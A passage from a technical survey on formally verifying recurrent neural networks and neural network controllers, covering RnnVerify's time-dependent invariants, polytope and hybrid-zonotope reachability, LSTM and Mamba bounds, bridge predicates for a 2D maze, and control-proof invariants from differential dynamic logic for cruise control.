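v₂ = ReLU(−m₁ + m₂ + x)

Again, x lies in [−3, 3] and t runs from 1 to 3. If m₂ were always 0, an upper slope of 8 would work for the first unit, since 8(t − 1) + 3 ≤ 8t. But m₂ can be 3 after one step, so the upper slope for m₂ must be at least 3. At t = 3 the first unit can then reach 16 + 6 + 3 = 25, which exceeds its limit of 8 · 3 = 24, so its slope must rise to 9.

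Changing one slope can invalidate another, so RnnVerify uses a mixed-integer linear program to choose all of a layer's slopes at once. The constraints require that if all units are within their bounds before a step, they remain within them after it. The solver minimizes the total gap between upper and lower slopes. If the resulting bounds are too weak to prove the property, RnnVerify adds constraints that force tighter slopes and solves again.

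The program repeats these constraints for every time step, so it grows with the sequence length, but it covers only one layer at a time. Solving it was never the bottleneck in the tests. Marabou then checks the resulting bounds independently.

### Results on speaker recognition

Jacoby and colleagues trained six networks to distinguish 20 speakers. Each has about 220 neurons, with one or two recurrent layers followed by five layers without memory. They chose 25 random inputs and held each one constant for 2 to 20 steps, which gives 6 × 25 × 19 = 2,850 queries. In each query, every input value can change by up to 0.01 at every step, and the question is whether the second-ranked speaker can then score at least as high as the winner at the last step.

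RnnVerify proved 1,919 queries, or 67%, and the other 931 were inconclusive. The median time was 5.4 seconds and the longest was 95 minutes. The induction checks took 85% of the time. This table shows how many of the 25 inputs it proved at four sequence lengths, and how many of the 475 queries for each network:

| Memory units per layer | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | All lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
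| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 475 |
| 2 and 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 475 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 | 336 |
| 4 and 2 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 | 329 |
| 4 and 4 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 240 |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 64 |

Almost half of the proofs come from the two networks with only two memory units per layer. With eight units in one layer, the method fails for most inputs after just three steps. The queries are also easier than real speaker recognition, because they hold the input constant, while a real voice changes, and they check only the second-ranked speaker, so one of the other 18 might still win.

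Jacoby and colleagues compared RnnVerify with RNSVerify, a tool based on unrolling, on a separate, smaller network. Both tools proved every query of up to 20 steps, but RNSVerify's running time rose much faster with the number of steps. For one query of 180 steps, RnnVerify took 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had not finished after 24 hours. The invariant therefore removes most of the running time that a long sequence adds, but on the larger networks precision is the limiting factor.

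### Why linear bounds loosen

The bounds in the template keep growing with t, while the neurons' real values usually level off. A unit that forgets half of its memory at every step shows the problem:

v = ReLU(0.5m + x), with x in [−3, 3]

If every input is 3, the memory goes from 0 to 3, 4.5 and 5.25, and never exceeds 6. The template requires a bound of 0 at t = 1, so its slope must be at least 3 to cover the first step. The best upper bound is therefore 3(t − 1), the same as for the toy network that forgets nothing. At step 20 this bound is 57.

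The constant bound m ≤ 6 would be far better. It is inductive, because 0.5 × 6 + 3 = 6, and it holds for sequences of any length. RnnVerify cannot find it because its template has no constant term. The general method allows other templates if the verifier supports them. Jacoby and colleagues chose linear bounds because most verifiers support them.

### Growing a polytope until it closes

*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis* (Zhang, Shinn and colleagues, 2020) looks for invariants without a time variable. Its network imitates a psychology experiment in which a person watches moving dots and reports whether they drift left or right. The network has seven recurrent neurons and runs for 110 steps. The input is fixed for the first 10 steps and gives noisy evidence about the direction for the next 50. The network answers during the last 50.

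The basic method propagates polytopes exactly. Wherever a ReLU can be on or off, it cuts the polytope in two and maps each piece separately, so the number of pieces can grow exponentially. To avoid this, the method tries to turn a polytope P into an inductive invariant:

1. Compute the image of P after one step, for every permitted input.
2. If the image lies inside P and P is safe, stop following P.
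3. Otherwise, move the faces of P outwards until it contains the image, and repeat.
4. If P becomes unsafe, give up on it and try again from its exact image.

This is fixpoint iteration with a join, and it works here because the range of inputs stays the same for 50 steps. The iteration may never stop. The standard widening operator would force it to stop, but Zhang and colleagues considered that operator too coarse.

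They tested whether the network always chooses the correct direction when all the evidence lies in a given range. They compared three versions of their method with NNV, a toolbox that uses star sets, another representation of polytopes. The numbers below count the ranges for which a method settled the question within 100 minutes:

| Ranges | Exact polytopes | Merged and refined polytopes | Polytopes with invariants | NNV, exact | NNV, approximate |
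|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 easy | 19 | 19 | 19 | 16 | 19 |
| 8 hard, positive evidence | 4 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 hard, negative evidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| All 30 | 23 | 26 | 27 | 19 | 25 |

The paper prints a total of 25 for the merged polytopes, but its rows add up to 26. Interval arithmetic alone settles the 19 easy ranges, so the invariants matter only for the hard ones. With positive evidence, the difficulty is the number of polytopes, and an invariant makes it unnecessary to follow the safe ones. With negative evidence, single polytopes become too complicated, with around 100,000 faces within 15 steps. Star sets do not store these faces and settle each of the three ranges in about half a second. But checking whether one star set contains another would require converting them back, so star sets are less suitable for finding invariants.

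On a harder property, exact NNV settled 29 of 48 ranges, while the invariant method settled 23. The polytope calculations use ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues believe the rounding errors are insignificant but do not bound them, so the results are slightly weaker than a strict proof.

### Exact sets for a closed loop

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses hybrid zonotopes, which extend ordinary zonotopes by restricting some coefficients to −1 or 1 and allowing linear equations to link the coefficients. One hybrid zonotope can therefore represent both branches of a ReLU exactly, so the analysis avoids splitting sets into separate pieces.

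The system uses one recurrent network to imitate the plant and another to imitate the controller. The method computes the set of all pairs (x₁, xₜ), where x₁ is an initial state and xₜ is the state reached from it at step t. Restricting x₁ to the initial set gives the forward reachable set, and restricting xₜ to the unsafe states gives the backward reachable set.

The paper calls this reachability without unrolling because the method never builds a larger network. The descriptions of the sets still grow with time, because each undecided ReLU at each step adds one binary coefficient, four continuous ones and three equations. In the paper's example, a pair of carts connected by springs, the plant network has four memory units and the controller network has eight. The number of undecided ReLUs rises from three at step two to nine at step five, where the example ends.

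To limit this growth, the user can set a maximum number of binary coefficients. For an undecided ReLU with inputs in [l, h], the smallest convex enclosure is a triangle with area −lh/2. The method keeps the ReLUs with the largest triangles exact and replaces the others with their triangles. If the limit covers every undecided ReLU, a failed safety check means the network system is unsafe. This conclusion applies to the two trained networks, which only approximate the physical carts and their original controller. The method covers only a fixed number of steps and finds no invariant.

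### LSTMs

Many practical recurrent networks are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which RnnVerify does not support. An LSTM updates its memory c with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current input and its previous output:

c ← f·c + i·g

The gate f determines how much memory to keep, and the gate i determines how much of the new content g to add. A verifier has to enclose the products of f with the memory and i with g, as well as the sigmoid and tanh functions that produce the gates and the content. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) encloses the nonlinear parts between planes. It chooses planes that keep the enclosed volume and surface area small, then substitutes backwards as DeepPoly does.

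*Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) starts with linear bounds on the unrolled network. If these don't prove robustness, its tool uses branch and bound, splitting on undecided neurons. It gives priority to neurons with a large estimated influence on the result and splits early time steps first, because a tighter bound there improves all the later ones.

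Splitting helps less as sequences get longer. For a tanh network with 64 hidden neurons that reads CIFAR-10 images as sequences, splitting made 30 of 50 failed proofs succeed at 8 steps, but only 4 of 50 at 32 steps. Across four sizes of LSTM, it made 112 of 176 succeed at two steps and 42 of 200 at seven. Each additional LSTM step adds four gate approximations, so a single split removes a smaller share of the total error.

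Even these numbers somewhat overstate the method's benefit. Lin and Hong increase the permitted perturbation in steps of 0.001 until the plain bounds fail, and count a proof as rescued if splitting succeeds at that size. The gain in certified robustness may therefore be as small as 0.001.

### State-space models

State-space models such as Mamba are a newer kind of recurrent network. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) found only limited work on their formal properties. Yet their memory has a useful structure. Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, write the update of one Mamba memory cell as

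h ← a·h + (1 − a)·c, with a = e^(−λΔ)

The decay rate λ is fixed, while the timescale Δ and the value c depend on the input. Both λ and Δ are positive, so a lies between 0 and 1 and the new memory is a weighted average of the old memory and c. If c always lies in [−M, M] and h starts there, h stays there. The interval is therefore an inductive invariant for sequences of any length, and finding it requires no search over time steps. The same argument gives the constant bound for the unit that forgets half of its memory, because 0.5m + x is the average of m and 2x, and 2x is at most 6. Each Mamba block normalises its input, so interval arithmetic can find an M that holds for every input.

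A bounded memory can still be very sensitive to small changes in the input. Humphries and Midgley therefore compare two runs that start from the same state in [−M, M]. At each step, their values of c differ by at most η, and their timescales by at most a factor of e^ρ. The theorem limits the gap between the two memories to

E = η + 2M(e^ρ − 1)

at every sequence length. The proof shows that after each step the gap is at most a·(old gap) + (1 − a)·E. This is another weighted average, so a gap that starts at zero never exceeds E. An earlier bound by Cao and colleagues limits the absolute difference between the timescales instead of their ratio. The resulting errors can add up at every step, and the bound grows linearly with the length unless the timescale has a positive minimum.

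For small changes to a single cell, E is within a factor of about two of the best possible bound. The result for whole blocks is much weaker. Humphries and Midgley trained small two-block models on one day of stock market data. In the model whose timescale stays within a fixed range, an older type of bound is tighter than the new one for at most the first eight steps. By step 5,000, it is about 540 times looser if it doesn't use the minimum timescale. The new bounds still allow a block's output to change by 6 to 18 million times the change in its normalised input. The changes that gradient attacks find are at least 300,000 times smaller than these bounds allow.

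Most of this slack comes from assuming the worst case at every stage of the block, over all possible inputs. For small perturbations around one known input, a bound that uses the actual timescales and memory values is at most 12.7 times what the attacks find. The general bound applies to a version of Mamba whose update differs slightly from the one in the released code. Bounding the released version also requires an upper limit on the timescale.

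## Checking one candidate invariant in a 2D maze

An invariant for a recurrent network bounds the network's memory, so one evaluation of the network is enough to check it. If a controller has no memory, all of the state is in the plant, and the check has to combine an evaluation of the network with a step of the plant. Zhou and Tripakis developed a method for this check and tested it on a network that steers an object across a plane.

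### The maze

The state is the object's position (x, y). The network reads the position and outputs two numbers, a and b, which move the object:

x′ = x + 0.1a, y′ = y + 0.1b

Four boxes define the problem:

| Box | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Initial states | [0.3, 0.4] | [0.6, 0.7] |
| Goal | [0.8, 0.9] | [0.8, 0.9] |
| Safe states | [0.22, 0.98] | [0.54, 0.98] |
| Candidate invariant | [0.25, 0.95] | [0.55, 0.95] |

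The maze has no inner walls. The object only has to stay inside the safe box, and the proof does not cover whether it reaches the goal.

Zhou and Tripakis supplied the candidate by hand and used the same one for every network. It contains the initial box and lies inside the safe box, so it only remains to check that no step from inside the candidate leaves it. For x, this means that 0.25 ≤ x + 0.1a ≤ 0.95 at every position in the candidate, so a must not be positive on the right edge, where x = 0.95, or negative on the left edge, where x = 0.25. A network whose output points even slightly outwards at an edge fails the check, whether or not the object ever gets there.

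### Why a single query is hard

A single query could check whether the network's output and the plant's rule take any position inside the candidate to a position outside it. We can encode the whole query for an SMT solver such as Z3, but the solver has to reason about every ReLU in the network.

Network verifiers handle ReLUs better, but Zhou and Tripakis could not encode the plant in a form the verifiers supported. They first tried to write the plant's rule into the conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. This failed because x + 0.1a combines an input with an output, which they say existing verifiers cannot handle. They then tried to add the plant to the network as extra layers, but the verifiers typically could not add a network's input to its output. A plant with several possible successors poses a further problem, because a network gives only one output for each input.

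The first limitation was probably not universal. RnnVerify's induction check compares an output with a bound that depends on the time t, which is one of the inputs, and Marabou was already handling such checks in 2020.

### Bridge predicates

The method divides the query in two with a bridge predicate, a condition B that connects the network to the plant:

1. If a state lies in the candidate and the network outputs a for it, then B holds.
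2. If B holds and the plant takes a step, the new state lies in the candidate.

Together these imply that no step leaves the candidate. A network verifier can handle the first condition and an SMT solver the second.

The simplest bridge restricts only the network's outputs, but this can be too weak. For example, suppose a counter s should run through 0, 1, 2, 3 and then return to 0. The plant resets s to 0 if the network's output a is at least 0, and otherwise adds 1. The network outputs −1 when s is 0, 1 or 2, and outputs 1 when s is 3. The candidate 0 ≤ s ≤ 3 is inductive, but the tightest condition on the output alone is "a is −1 or 1". This allows s = 3 together with a = −1, which takes the counter to 4.

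A bridge that also includes the input solves the problem: either s is 0, 1 or 2 and a = −1, or s = 3 and a = 1. The first case leads to 1, 2 or 3, and the second leads to 0. The output-only bridge failed for the same reason as the box calculation for the one-neuron controller, which lost the relation between x and u.

If the candidate is inductive, a suitable bridge always exists, because B can require that the state lies in the candidate and that a is the network's exact output. But the second condition then contains the whole network, so a useful bridge has to be simpler.

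### Splitting the candidate

The algorithm builds the bridge from pieces of the candidate. It starts with the whole candidate as one piece and repeats these operations:

1. Take a piece p and compute a box ψ that contains the network's outputs for every state in p. AutoLiRPA, the bounding engine of the verifier α,β-CROWN, does this.
2. Use Z3 to check whether every plant step from a state in p, with outputs in ψ, ends in the candidate. If so, add the pair (p, ψ) to the bridge.
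3. If not, check whether every such step ends outside the candidate. If so, stop and report that the candidate is not inductive.
4. Otherwise, halve p along each dimension and put the new pieces on the list.

If the list becomes empty, the candidate is inductive. The first bridge condition needs no separate check because each box ψ contains the network's outputs by construction. In their conference talk, Zhou and Tripakis point out that the solver can check the pieces in parallel.

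A one-dimensional version shows the splitting at work. Suppose the network computes a = 0.85 − x and the candidate is [0.25, 0.95]:

| Piece | Bounds on a | Bounds on x′ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.95] | [−0.1, 0.6] | [0.24, 1.01] | split |
| [0.25, 0.6] | [0.25, 0.6] | [0.275, 0.66] | passes |
| [0.6, 0.95] | [−0.1, 0.25] | [0.59, 0.975] | split |
| [0.6, 0.775] | [0.075, 0.25] | [0.6075, 0.8] | passes |
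| [0.775, 0.95] | [−0.1, 0.075] | [0.765, 0.9575] | split |
| [0.775, 0.8625] | [−0.0125, 0.075] | [0.77375, 0.87] | passes |
| [0.8625, 0.95] | [−0.1, −0.0125] | [0.8525, 0.94875] | passes |

The four pieces that pass, together with their bounds on a, form the bridge. The splits would be unnecessary if the network were substituted into the plant's rule, because the result, x′ = 0.9x + 0.085, lies in [0.31, 0.94] for every state in the candidate.

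The algorithm may also run forever. If the network computes a = 0.95 − x instead, then x′ = 0.9x + 0.095, which never exceeds 0.95, so the candidate is still inductive. But for a piece of width w at the right edge, a ranges over [0, w] and the upper bound on x′ is 0.95 + 0.1w. The piece never passes, however small it is, and the falsification test never succeeds either. Zhou and Tripakis acknowledge that the algorithm may not terminate, although it did in all their tests.

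The falsification test in step 3 is sound even if ψ is too large. The piece contains at least one state, the network's true output for that state lies in ψ, and the plant always has a successor, so at least one real step leaves the candidate. If the plant has several possible successors, the test is stricter than necessary, because it requires all of them to lie outside the candidate when one would be enough to break inductiveness.

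### Results for eighteen networks

Zhou and Tripakis trained nine two-layer networks, with 32 to 1,024 neurons per layer, for the plant described above. They trained another nine for a noisy plant:

x′ = x + 0.1ca, y′ = y + 0.1cb, with c anywhere in [0.5, 1]

They compared the split check with a single Z3 query for network and plant together. Times are in seconds, and "> 3,600" means that Z3 reached the one-hour limit:

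| Network | Single query | Split check | Splits | Single query, noisy | Split check, noisy | Splits, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×32 | 51.59 | 0.73 | 12 | 39.73 | 0.83 | 14 |
| 2×40 | 113.69 | 0.70 | 13 | 296.61 | 0.66 | 13 |
| 2×48 | 410.14 | 0.52 | 10 | 3,002.20 | 0.42 | 8 |
| 2×56 | 1,203.76 | 0.42 | 8 | > 3,600 | 0.46 | 9 |
| 2×64 | > 3,600 | 0.76 | 15 | > 3,600 | 0.61 | 12 |
| 2×128 | > 3,600 | 2.21 (not inductive) | 64 | > 3,600 | 1.43 | 28 |
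| 2×256 | > 3,600 | 1.68 | 27 | > 3,600 | 1.18 | 23 |
| 2×512 | > 3,600 | 3.04 | 60 | > 3,600 | 2.30 | 45 |
| 2×1024 | > 3,600 | 1.94 | 38 | > 3,600 | 5.23 | 102 |

The split check proved the candidate inductive for 17 of the 18 networks and disproved it for one. It never took longer than 5.23 seconds.

The running time depends on the number of pieces and hardly on network size. Dividing each time by the number of calls to AutoLiRPA gives 12 to 16 milliseconds per piece for every network in the table. Without noise, the 2×1024 network needed 153 pieces and finished sooner than the 2×512 network, which needed 241.

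The candidate is inductive for the noisy plant exactly when it is inductive for c = 1, because the noise can only shorten a step. Since c is at most 1, the new position lies on the straight line between the old position and the end of the full step. If both ends are in the candidate box, so is everything between them. These tests confirm that the method accepts a plant with bounded nondeterminism, but they do not include noise that could push the object off course, such as a side wind.

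### The candidate that failed

For the 2×128 network without noise, the algorithm examined 160 pieces. It split 64 and proved 95. Every step from the remaining piece leaves the candidate, so the candidate is not inductive. The system may still be safe, because the object may never reach that piece from the initial box. Even if it does, the step may end in the margin of 0.01 to 0.03 between the candidate and the edge of the safe box. A different candidate might prove the same network safe.

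One possible repair is to remove the failing piece and check what remains, since the method also accepts unions of boxes. Steps into the removed piece would then count as leaving the candidate, so more pieces might have to be removed. Bak and Tran's search works backwards from a collision in a similar way. If the removals end with the initial box intact, the remaining set is an inductive invariant. Zhou and Tripakis do not report trying this.

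### Reachability tools on the same networks

Zhou and Tripakis also analyzed the networks without noise using NNV and JuliaReach, which propagate sets forward from the initial box. Each analysis covered 50 steps and took a few seconds. NNV failed to prove safety for the 2×40 and 2×512 networks, and JuliaReach failed for 2×512 and 2×1024, because the computed sets extended beyond the safe box. These are false alarms, since the inductive invariant proves all three networks safe for any number of steps.

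Neither tool is listed as failing on the 2×128 network, so both apparently proved it safe for 50 steps. Reachability analysis was therefore more informative than the invariant check for this network. In the same appendix, Zhou and Tripakis write that their tool verified safety in all tested scenarios, which contradicts their results table.

JuliaReach needs a continuous-time plant, so the motion was modeled as ẋ = 0.1a and ẏ = 0.1b, with each command held for one unit of time. This does not change whether the system is safe, because the object moves in a straight line between the positions of the original model, and a straight line between two points in the safe box stays in the box.

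Zhou and Tripakis did not intend these runs as a systematic comparison. The appendix does not mention splitting the initial box, a technique that made many of the harder competition proofs possible. The setup also favored the invariant check, which was given a well-chosen candidate, while the tools were given only the initial box.

### How far the method extends

In two dimensions, it is easy to draw a box that a sensible controller should stay inside. In the competition's cruise control benchmark, a box is a poor candidate because a useful invariant has to relate distance to speed. If the box includes states in which the ego car is faster than the lead car, it also includes states with the same speed difference at the smallest permitted distance, and the next step takes the distance below that minimum.

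Splitting also takes much more computation as the number of dimensions grows, because the algorithm halves every dimension at once. This gives four pieces in the maze but 4,096 for the quadrotor's twelve variables. α,β-CROWN avoids this jump by splitting one dimension at a time. Like CLIPPER, it can choose the dimension that seems likely to improve the bound most.

α,β-CROWN can now also handle this kind of network and plant together. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, begin with an example that bounds x + 0.1N(x) for a network N, the same form as the maze's update. They treat a bounded disturbance as an additional input with its own range. In principle, the verifier could therefore check the maze without a bridge and keep the relation between position and command, but Li and colleagues do not test this case.

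The standard language for verifier queries has also become more precise. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a grammar in which a condition such as x + 0.1a ≤ 0.95 is valid, although individual verifiers may not support it. Bridges remain useful for plants whose rules a verifier cannot express.

Zhou and Tripakis call the invariant method exact, in contrast to reachability analysis, but only the mathematical check is exact. Computers round numbers when they run a network, and Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that no current verifier they know of guarantees the output of a deployed network. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the computer's operations and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. The maze networks were not built to do this,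 so their rounding errors are probably tiny, but even a tiny error could invalidate a proof that allows x′ to equal 0.95 exactly. One remedy is to require every step to end slightly inside the candidate.

### Finding an invariant by reachability

Zhou and Tripakis leave the search for a candidate to future work. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) computes invariant sets as unions of boxes. From each state in such a set, some permitted command can keep the system inside, but a particular network may choose a different command, so the set may not be invariant under that network.

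Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, use reachability analysis to find an invariant for a fixed network. Their fixpoint iteration keeps the sets from all steps as a union instead of joining them into one shape. It stops when a new set lies inside the union of the earlier ones, and that union is then an inductive invariant. If a set contains an unsafe state before this happens, the result is inconclusive. The iteration may also never stop.

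In Bacci and colleagues' method, the network must choose from a finite list of actions, such as braking or accelerating. For each action, one mixed-integer linear program encodes the network, the condition that it prefers this action, and the plant's rule. The method therefore combined network and plant in a single query two years before the maze tests. Since the maze's plant is linear, the same kind of program could express the maze's inductiveness check. Z3 with default settings is therefore probably a weak baseline.

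The solver takes a fixed list of directions, called a template, and finds how far the next states extend in each one. These limits define a polyhedron. Boxes use only the directions of the individual variables, and octagons add the sums and differences of pairs of variables.

Whether a proof is possible can depend on the template. In the cruise control example from Bacci and colleagues, the lead car drives at a constant 28 m/s, and the ego car accelerates or brakes at 1 m/s². The state is unsafe if the distance between them falls to zero. Boxes don't preserve this distance, so they produce false alarms. Octagons do preserve it, but the cars drive on forever, so each new set contains positions that no earlier set covered. With a custom template that bounds the distance and the speed difference but ignores absolute position, new sets can eventually fall inside earlier ones.

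These are the results with a limit of 300 seconds per network. The averages cover only successful proofs:

| System | Template | Networks proved safe | Average steps until closed | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | boxes | 11 of 11 | 237 | 40 |
| Bouncing ball | octagons | 11 of 11 | 203 | 47 |
| Cruise control | custom | 20 of 22 | 467 | 171 |
| Cruise control with sensor error | custom | 5 of 22 | 226 | 124 |
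| Cart-pole, 0.001 s steps | custom | 4 of 6 | 27 | 67 |
| Cart-pole, 0.02 s steps | custom | 3 of 6 | 100 | 174 |

With sensor errors of up to 0.05, 17 of the safety proofs for the cruise controllers failed, but none of these failures showed that a controller causes a crash. The results therefore do not establish Bacci and colleagues' conclusion that only a small fraction of the controllers remain safe with such errors.

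They also tried bounding the network separately. For each action, they computed the range of sensor readings for which the network might choose it, then used these ranges in place of the network. This amounts to a bridge with one piece per action, and it failed for every network.

Both methods need a person who understands the plant. For the maze, that person supplies the complete candidate invariant. With a template, they supply only the directions, and the solver searches for the limits. This search takes longer, with successful proofs taking 40 to 174 seconds on average for networks with two layers of at most 64 neurons, but the speeds can't be compared directly because the plants differ.

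## Invariants taken from a control proof

Zhou and Tripakis had to guess an invariant for the maze. For cars, trains and aircraft, control engineers have often already proved which actions keep the system safe, in proofs that don't involve neural networks. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) reuse such proofs. Their method, VerSAILLE, extracts an invariant and a condition on permitted actions from the control proof. A network verifier then only has to show that the network outputs only permitted actions whenever the system's state satisfies the invariant.

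### A logic for controllers and plants

Differential dynamic logic (dL) describes a controller and its plant as one program. Besides ordinary assignments, the program can contain:

- a free choice, a := *, which gives a any value
- a test, ?Q, which discards every run in which Q is false
- a differential equation, which runs for any length of time while a stated condition holds
- a loop, (…)*, which repeats any number of times

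The formula [α]S means that S is true after every run of the program α.

Take a simplified cruise control in which the lead car drives at constant speed. Let p be the gap between the cars, w the closing speed (the ego car's speed minus the lead car's) and a the ego car's acceleration, which lies between −B and A. The controller runs at least once every T seconds. One pass through the loop is

a := *; ?(a is permitted); t := 0; {p′ = −w, w′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T}

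where the prime marks a rate of change. With ctrl for the choice and the test, and plant for the rest, the safety claim is

start → [(ctrl; plant)*] p > 0

Since the loop can repeat any number of times, the claim has no time limit. The differential equation can stop at any moment up to T, so the claim also covers every moment between two commands.

The program ctrl is a control envelope. It allows every action that passes the test, so one proof covers many different controllers. Engineers develop the proof in KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover for dL.

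### When the following car may still accelerate

At full braking, the ego car needs w²/(2B) metres to slow to the lead car's speed. The invariant I therefore consists of the states with p > w²/(2B), or equivalently with a positive margin

m = 2Bp − w².

The margin changes at the rate −2Bw − 2wa = −2w(B + a). Full braking means a = −B, which makes this rate zero, so the margin stays constant and the car stays in I. Full braking is therefore always permitted inside I. (Teuber and colleagues print the invariant with ≥ instead of >. At exact equality, full braking would end with the cars touching, which violates p > 0.)

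With any weaker braking, the margin shrinks as long as the gap is closing, so the end of the longest possible period is usually the worst moment. By then the closing speed is w + aT and the gap is p − wT − aT²/2. The action a is permitted if the margin is still positive:

2B(p − wT − aT²/2) > (w + aT)²

The one exception is when braking stops the gap from closing before the period ends. The gap is smallest at that moment, so the envelope also requires p > w²/(2|a|).

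Suppose the lead car drives at 20 m/s and the ego car at 30 m/s, so w = 10 m/s. Let B be 5 m/s², A be 2 m/s² and T be 1 s.

| Action for the next second | Gap afterwards | Closing speed afterwards | Gap now must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 5 m/s² | p − 7.5 | 5 m/s | 10 m |
| Hold speed | p − 10 | 10 m/s | 20 m |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | p − 11 | 12 m/s | 25.4 m |

At a gap of 22 m, the ego car may hold its speed but not accelerate. If it accelerates anyway, the gap after one second is 11 m. The car then needs 14.4 m to slow down, so even full braking cannot prevent a collision.

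These limits depend heavily on the lead car keeping a constant speed. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) prove that a control envelope is safe when the lead car may brake at any time. If both cars can brake at 5 m/s², the lead car stops within 40 m. An ego car that accelerates for one more second covers 31 m and then needs 102.4 m to stop. The ego car may therefore accelerate only if the gap exceeds 31 + 102.4 − 40 = 93.4 m, plus the length of a car.

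### From the envelope to the network

Let N be a network that computes a from p and w. For the version with a constant lead car, the query asks whether any state satisfies all of these conditions:

- p and w lie in the ranges for which the network was trained
- 10p > w², so the state is in I
- a = N(p, w) is not a permitted action, which usually means that 10(p − w − a/2) ≤ (w + a)²

If the verifier proves that the network's action is permitted in every state in I, then I is an inductive invariant of the system with the network. The envelope could have chosen the same action, so the resulting motion is also a possible run of the envelope and the plant, and the control proof shows that no such run leaves I. Since the initial states lie in I and every state in I has a positive gap, the system is safe for unlimited time.

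The condition on actions works like Zhou and Tripakis's bridge predicate. The network verifier handles the step from state to action, and the theorem prover handles the step from action to next state. In VerSAILLE, the tool ModelPlex derives the condition from the envelope, so nobody has to search for a bridge predicate. The plant can also be more complicated than the maze's, because dL can prove invariants for differential equations without closed-form solutions.

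The guarantee covers only runs that stay within the ranges the network was trained on, because VerSAILLE builds those ranges into the plant as a test that discards every other run. If the range for the gap ends at 100 m, the proof does not cover a car that falls further behind and later catches up.

### Conditions with squares in them

Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, and the query contains squares. It also mixes "and" and "or" in ways that the verifiers' input format does not allow. Teuber and colleagues' algorithm, Mosaic, turns the query into many simpler ones:

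1. Add linear approximations of every curved condition, and keep the original.
2. Divide the input space into pieces that do not overlap. On each piece, the query consists of linear limits on the inputs and a list of forbidden outputs.
3. Run nnenum, a complete verifier for linear conditions, to find every region of a piece where the network gives a forbidden output. Within such a region each ReLU is fixed on or off, so the network is a linear function.
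4. Insert this linear function into the original curved conditions, and let the solver Z3 check whether the region contains a real violation.

In the example, (w − 5)² is never negative, so w² ≥ 10w − 25. Every state in I therefore satisfies the linear condition p > w − 2.5. A second linear condition, p > 3w − 22.5, follows in the same way from (w − 15)². At w = 10, both conditions require only a gap above 7.5 m, while I requires more than 10 m. If the network accelerates at a gap of 8 m, step 3 reports a violation, and step 4 discards it because the state is outside I.

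In step 4, Z3 handles only two unknowns, p and w, however large the network is. Mosaic is sound and complete for ReLU networks.

The division into pieces in step 2 keeps the number of queries manageable. For one of the aircraft networks described below, simply expanding the conditions could produce 39 trillion combinations, while Mosaic produced 19,000 queries.

### Cruise control for unlimited time

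Teuber and colleagues implemented Mosaic in a tool called N³V and trained two cruise controllers to follow a lead car moving at constant speed. One has two layers of 64 neurons and the other has four. The controller runs at least every 0.1 s, the gap ranges up to 100, and the relative speed ranges up to 200 in either direction. Acceleration and braking both go up to 100. If the units are metres and seconds, that is ten times the acceleration of gravity, so the example tests the method but doesn't model a realistic car.

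These are the running times in seconds, with finer approximations further down:

| Linear approximation | Two layers | Four layers | Four layers, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 228 | 277 |
| Coarse | 47 | 87 | 124 |
| Medium | 53 | 300 | 70 |
| Fine | 92 | 139 | 102 |

A coarse approximation always helped because it removes many false violations before Z3 has to check them. Finer approximations gave mixed results, probably because they also produce more queries.

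The original four-layer network took a forbidden action on about 3% of its inputs. One simulated run passed through a region of these inputs at a gap of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25, and ended in a crash. Teuber and colleagues then retrained the network, starting about 13% of the training runs inside the regions that N³V had found. After two rounds, the only remaining violations were at gaps below 0.08 and relative speeds close to zero. The network alone could still enter this remaining region, so the guarantee for unlimited time applies only to the network combined with emergency braking, which can take over there.

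For comparison, they gave four reachability tools a tiny part of the state space:

| Tool | Share of states | Seconds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | 0.009% | 711 | safe for 0.1 s |
| JuliaReach | 0.009% | – | undecided |
| CORA | 0.009% | – | undecided |
| POLAR | 0.009% | – | undecided |
| N³V | 100% | 124 | safe for unlimited time |

The comparison favours N³V because it started with a proved invariant, while the other tools had to compute the car's motion. Teuber and colleagues also chose the settings, trying 4 to 12 per tool. Current versions of CORA and JuliaReach finish in seconds on the competition's cruise control benchmark, but that benchmark has a different plant and covers only 5 s.

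Giving a reachability tool the invariant does not solve the problem either. Teuber and colleagues tried to use NNV to show that no step leaves I, but NNV cannot represent the curved edge of I, so they had to leave out a strip of states along it, where the network was most likely to fail. With one choice of settings, NNV then "verified" the original network despite its known violations.

General solvers did no better when Teuber and colleagues gave six of them the exact query for the retrained network. Mathematica ran out of memory, three others reached the 12-hour limit, and Z3 and a variant of it returned "unknown" after 30 to 38 minutes.

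### Vertical collision avoidance

The largest test is of networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend, whereas the horizontal ACAS Xu networks advise turns. There is a separate network for each previous advisory, each with six hidden layers of 45 neurons. In this test, a near mid-air collision also requires the aircraft to be less than 100 ft apart vertically.

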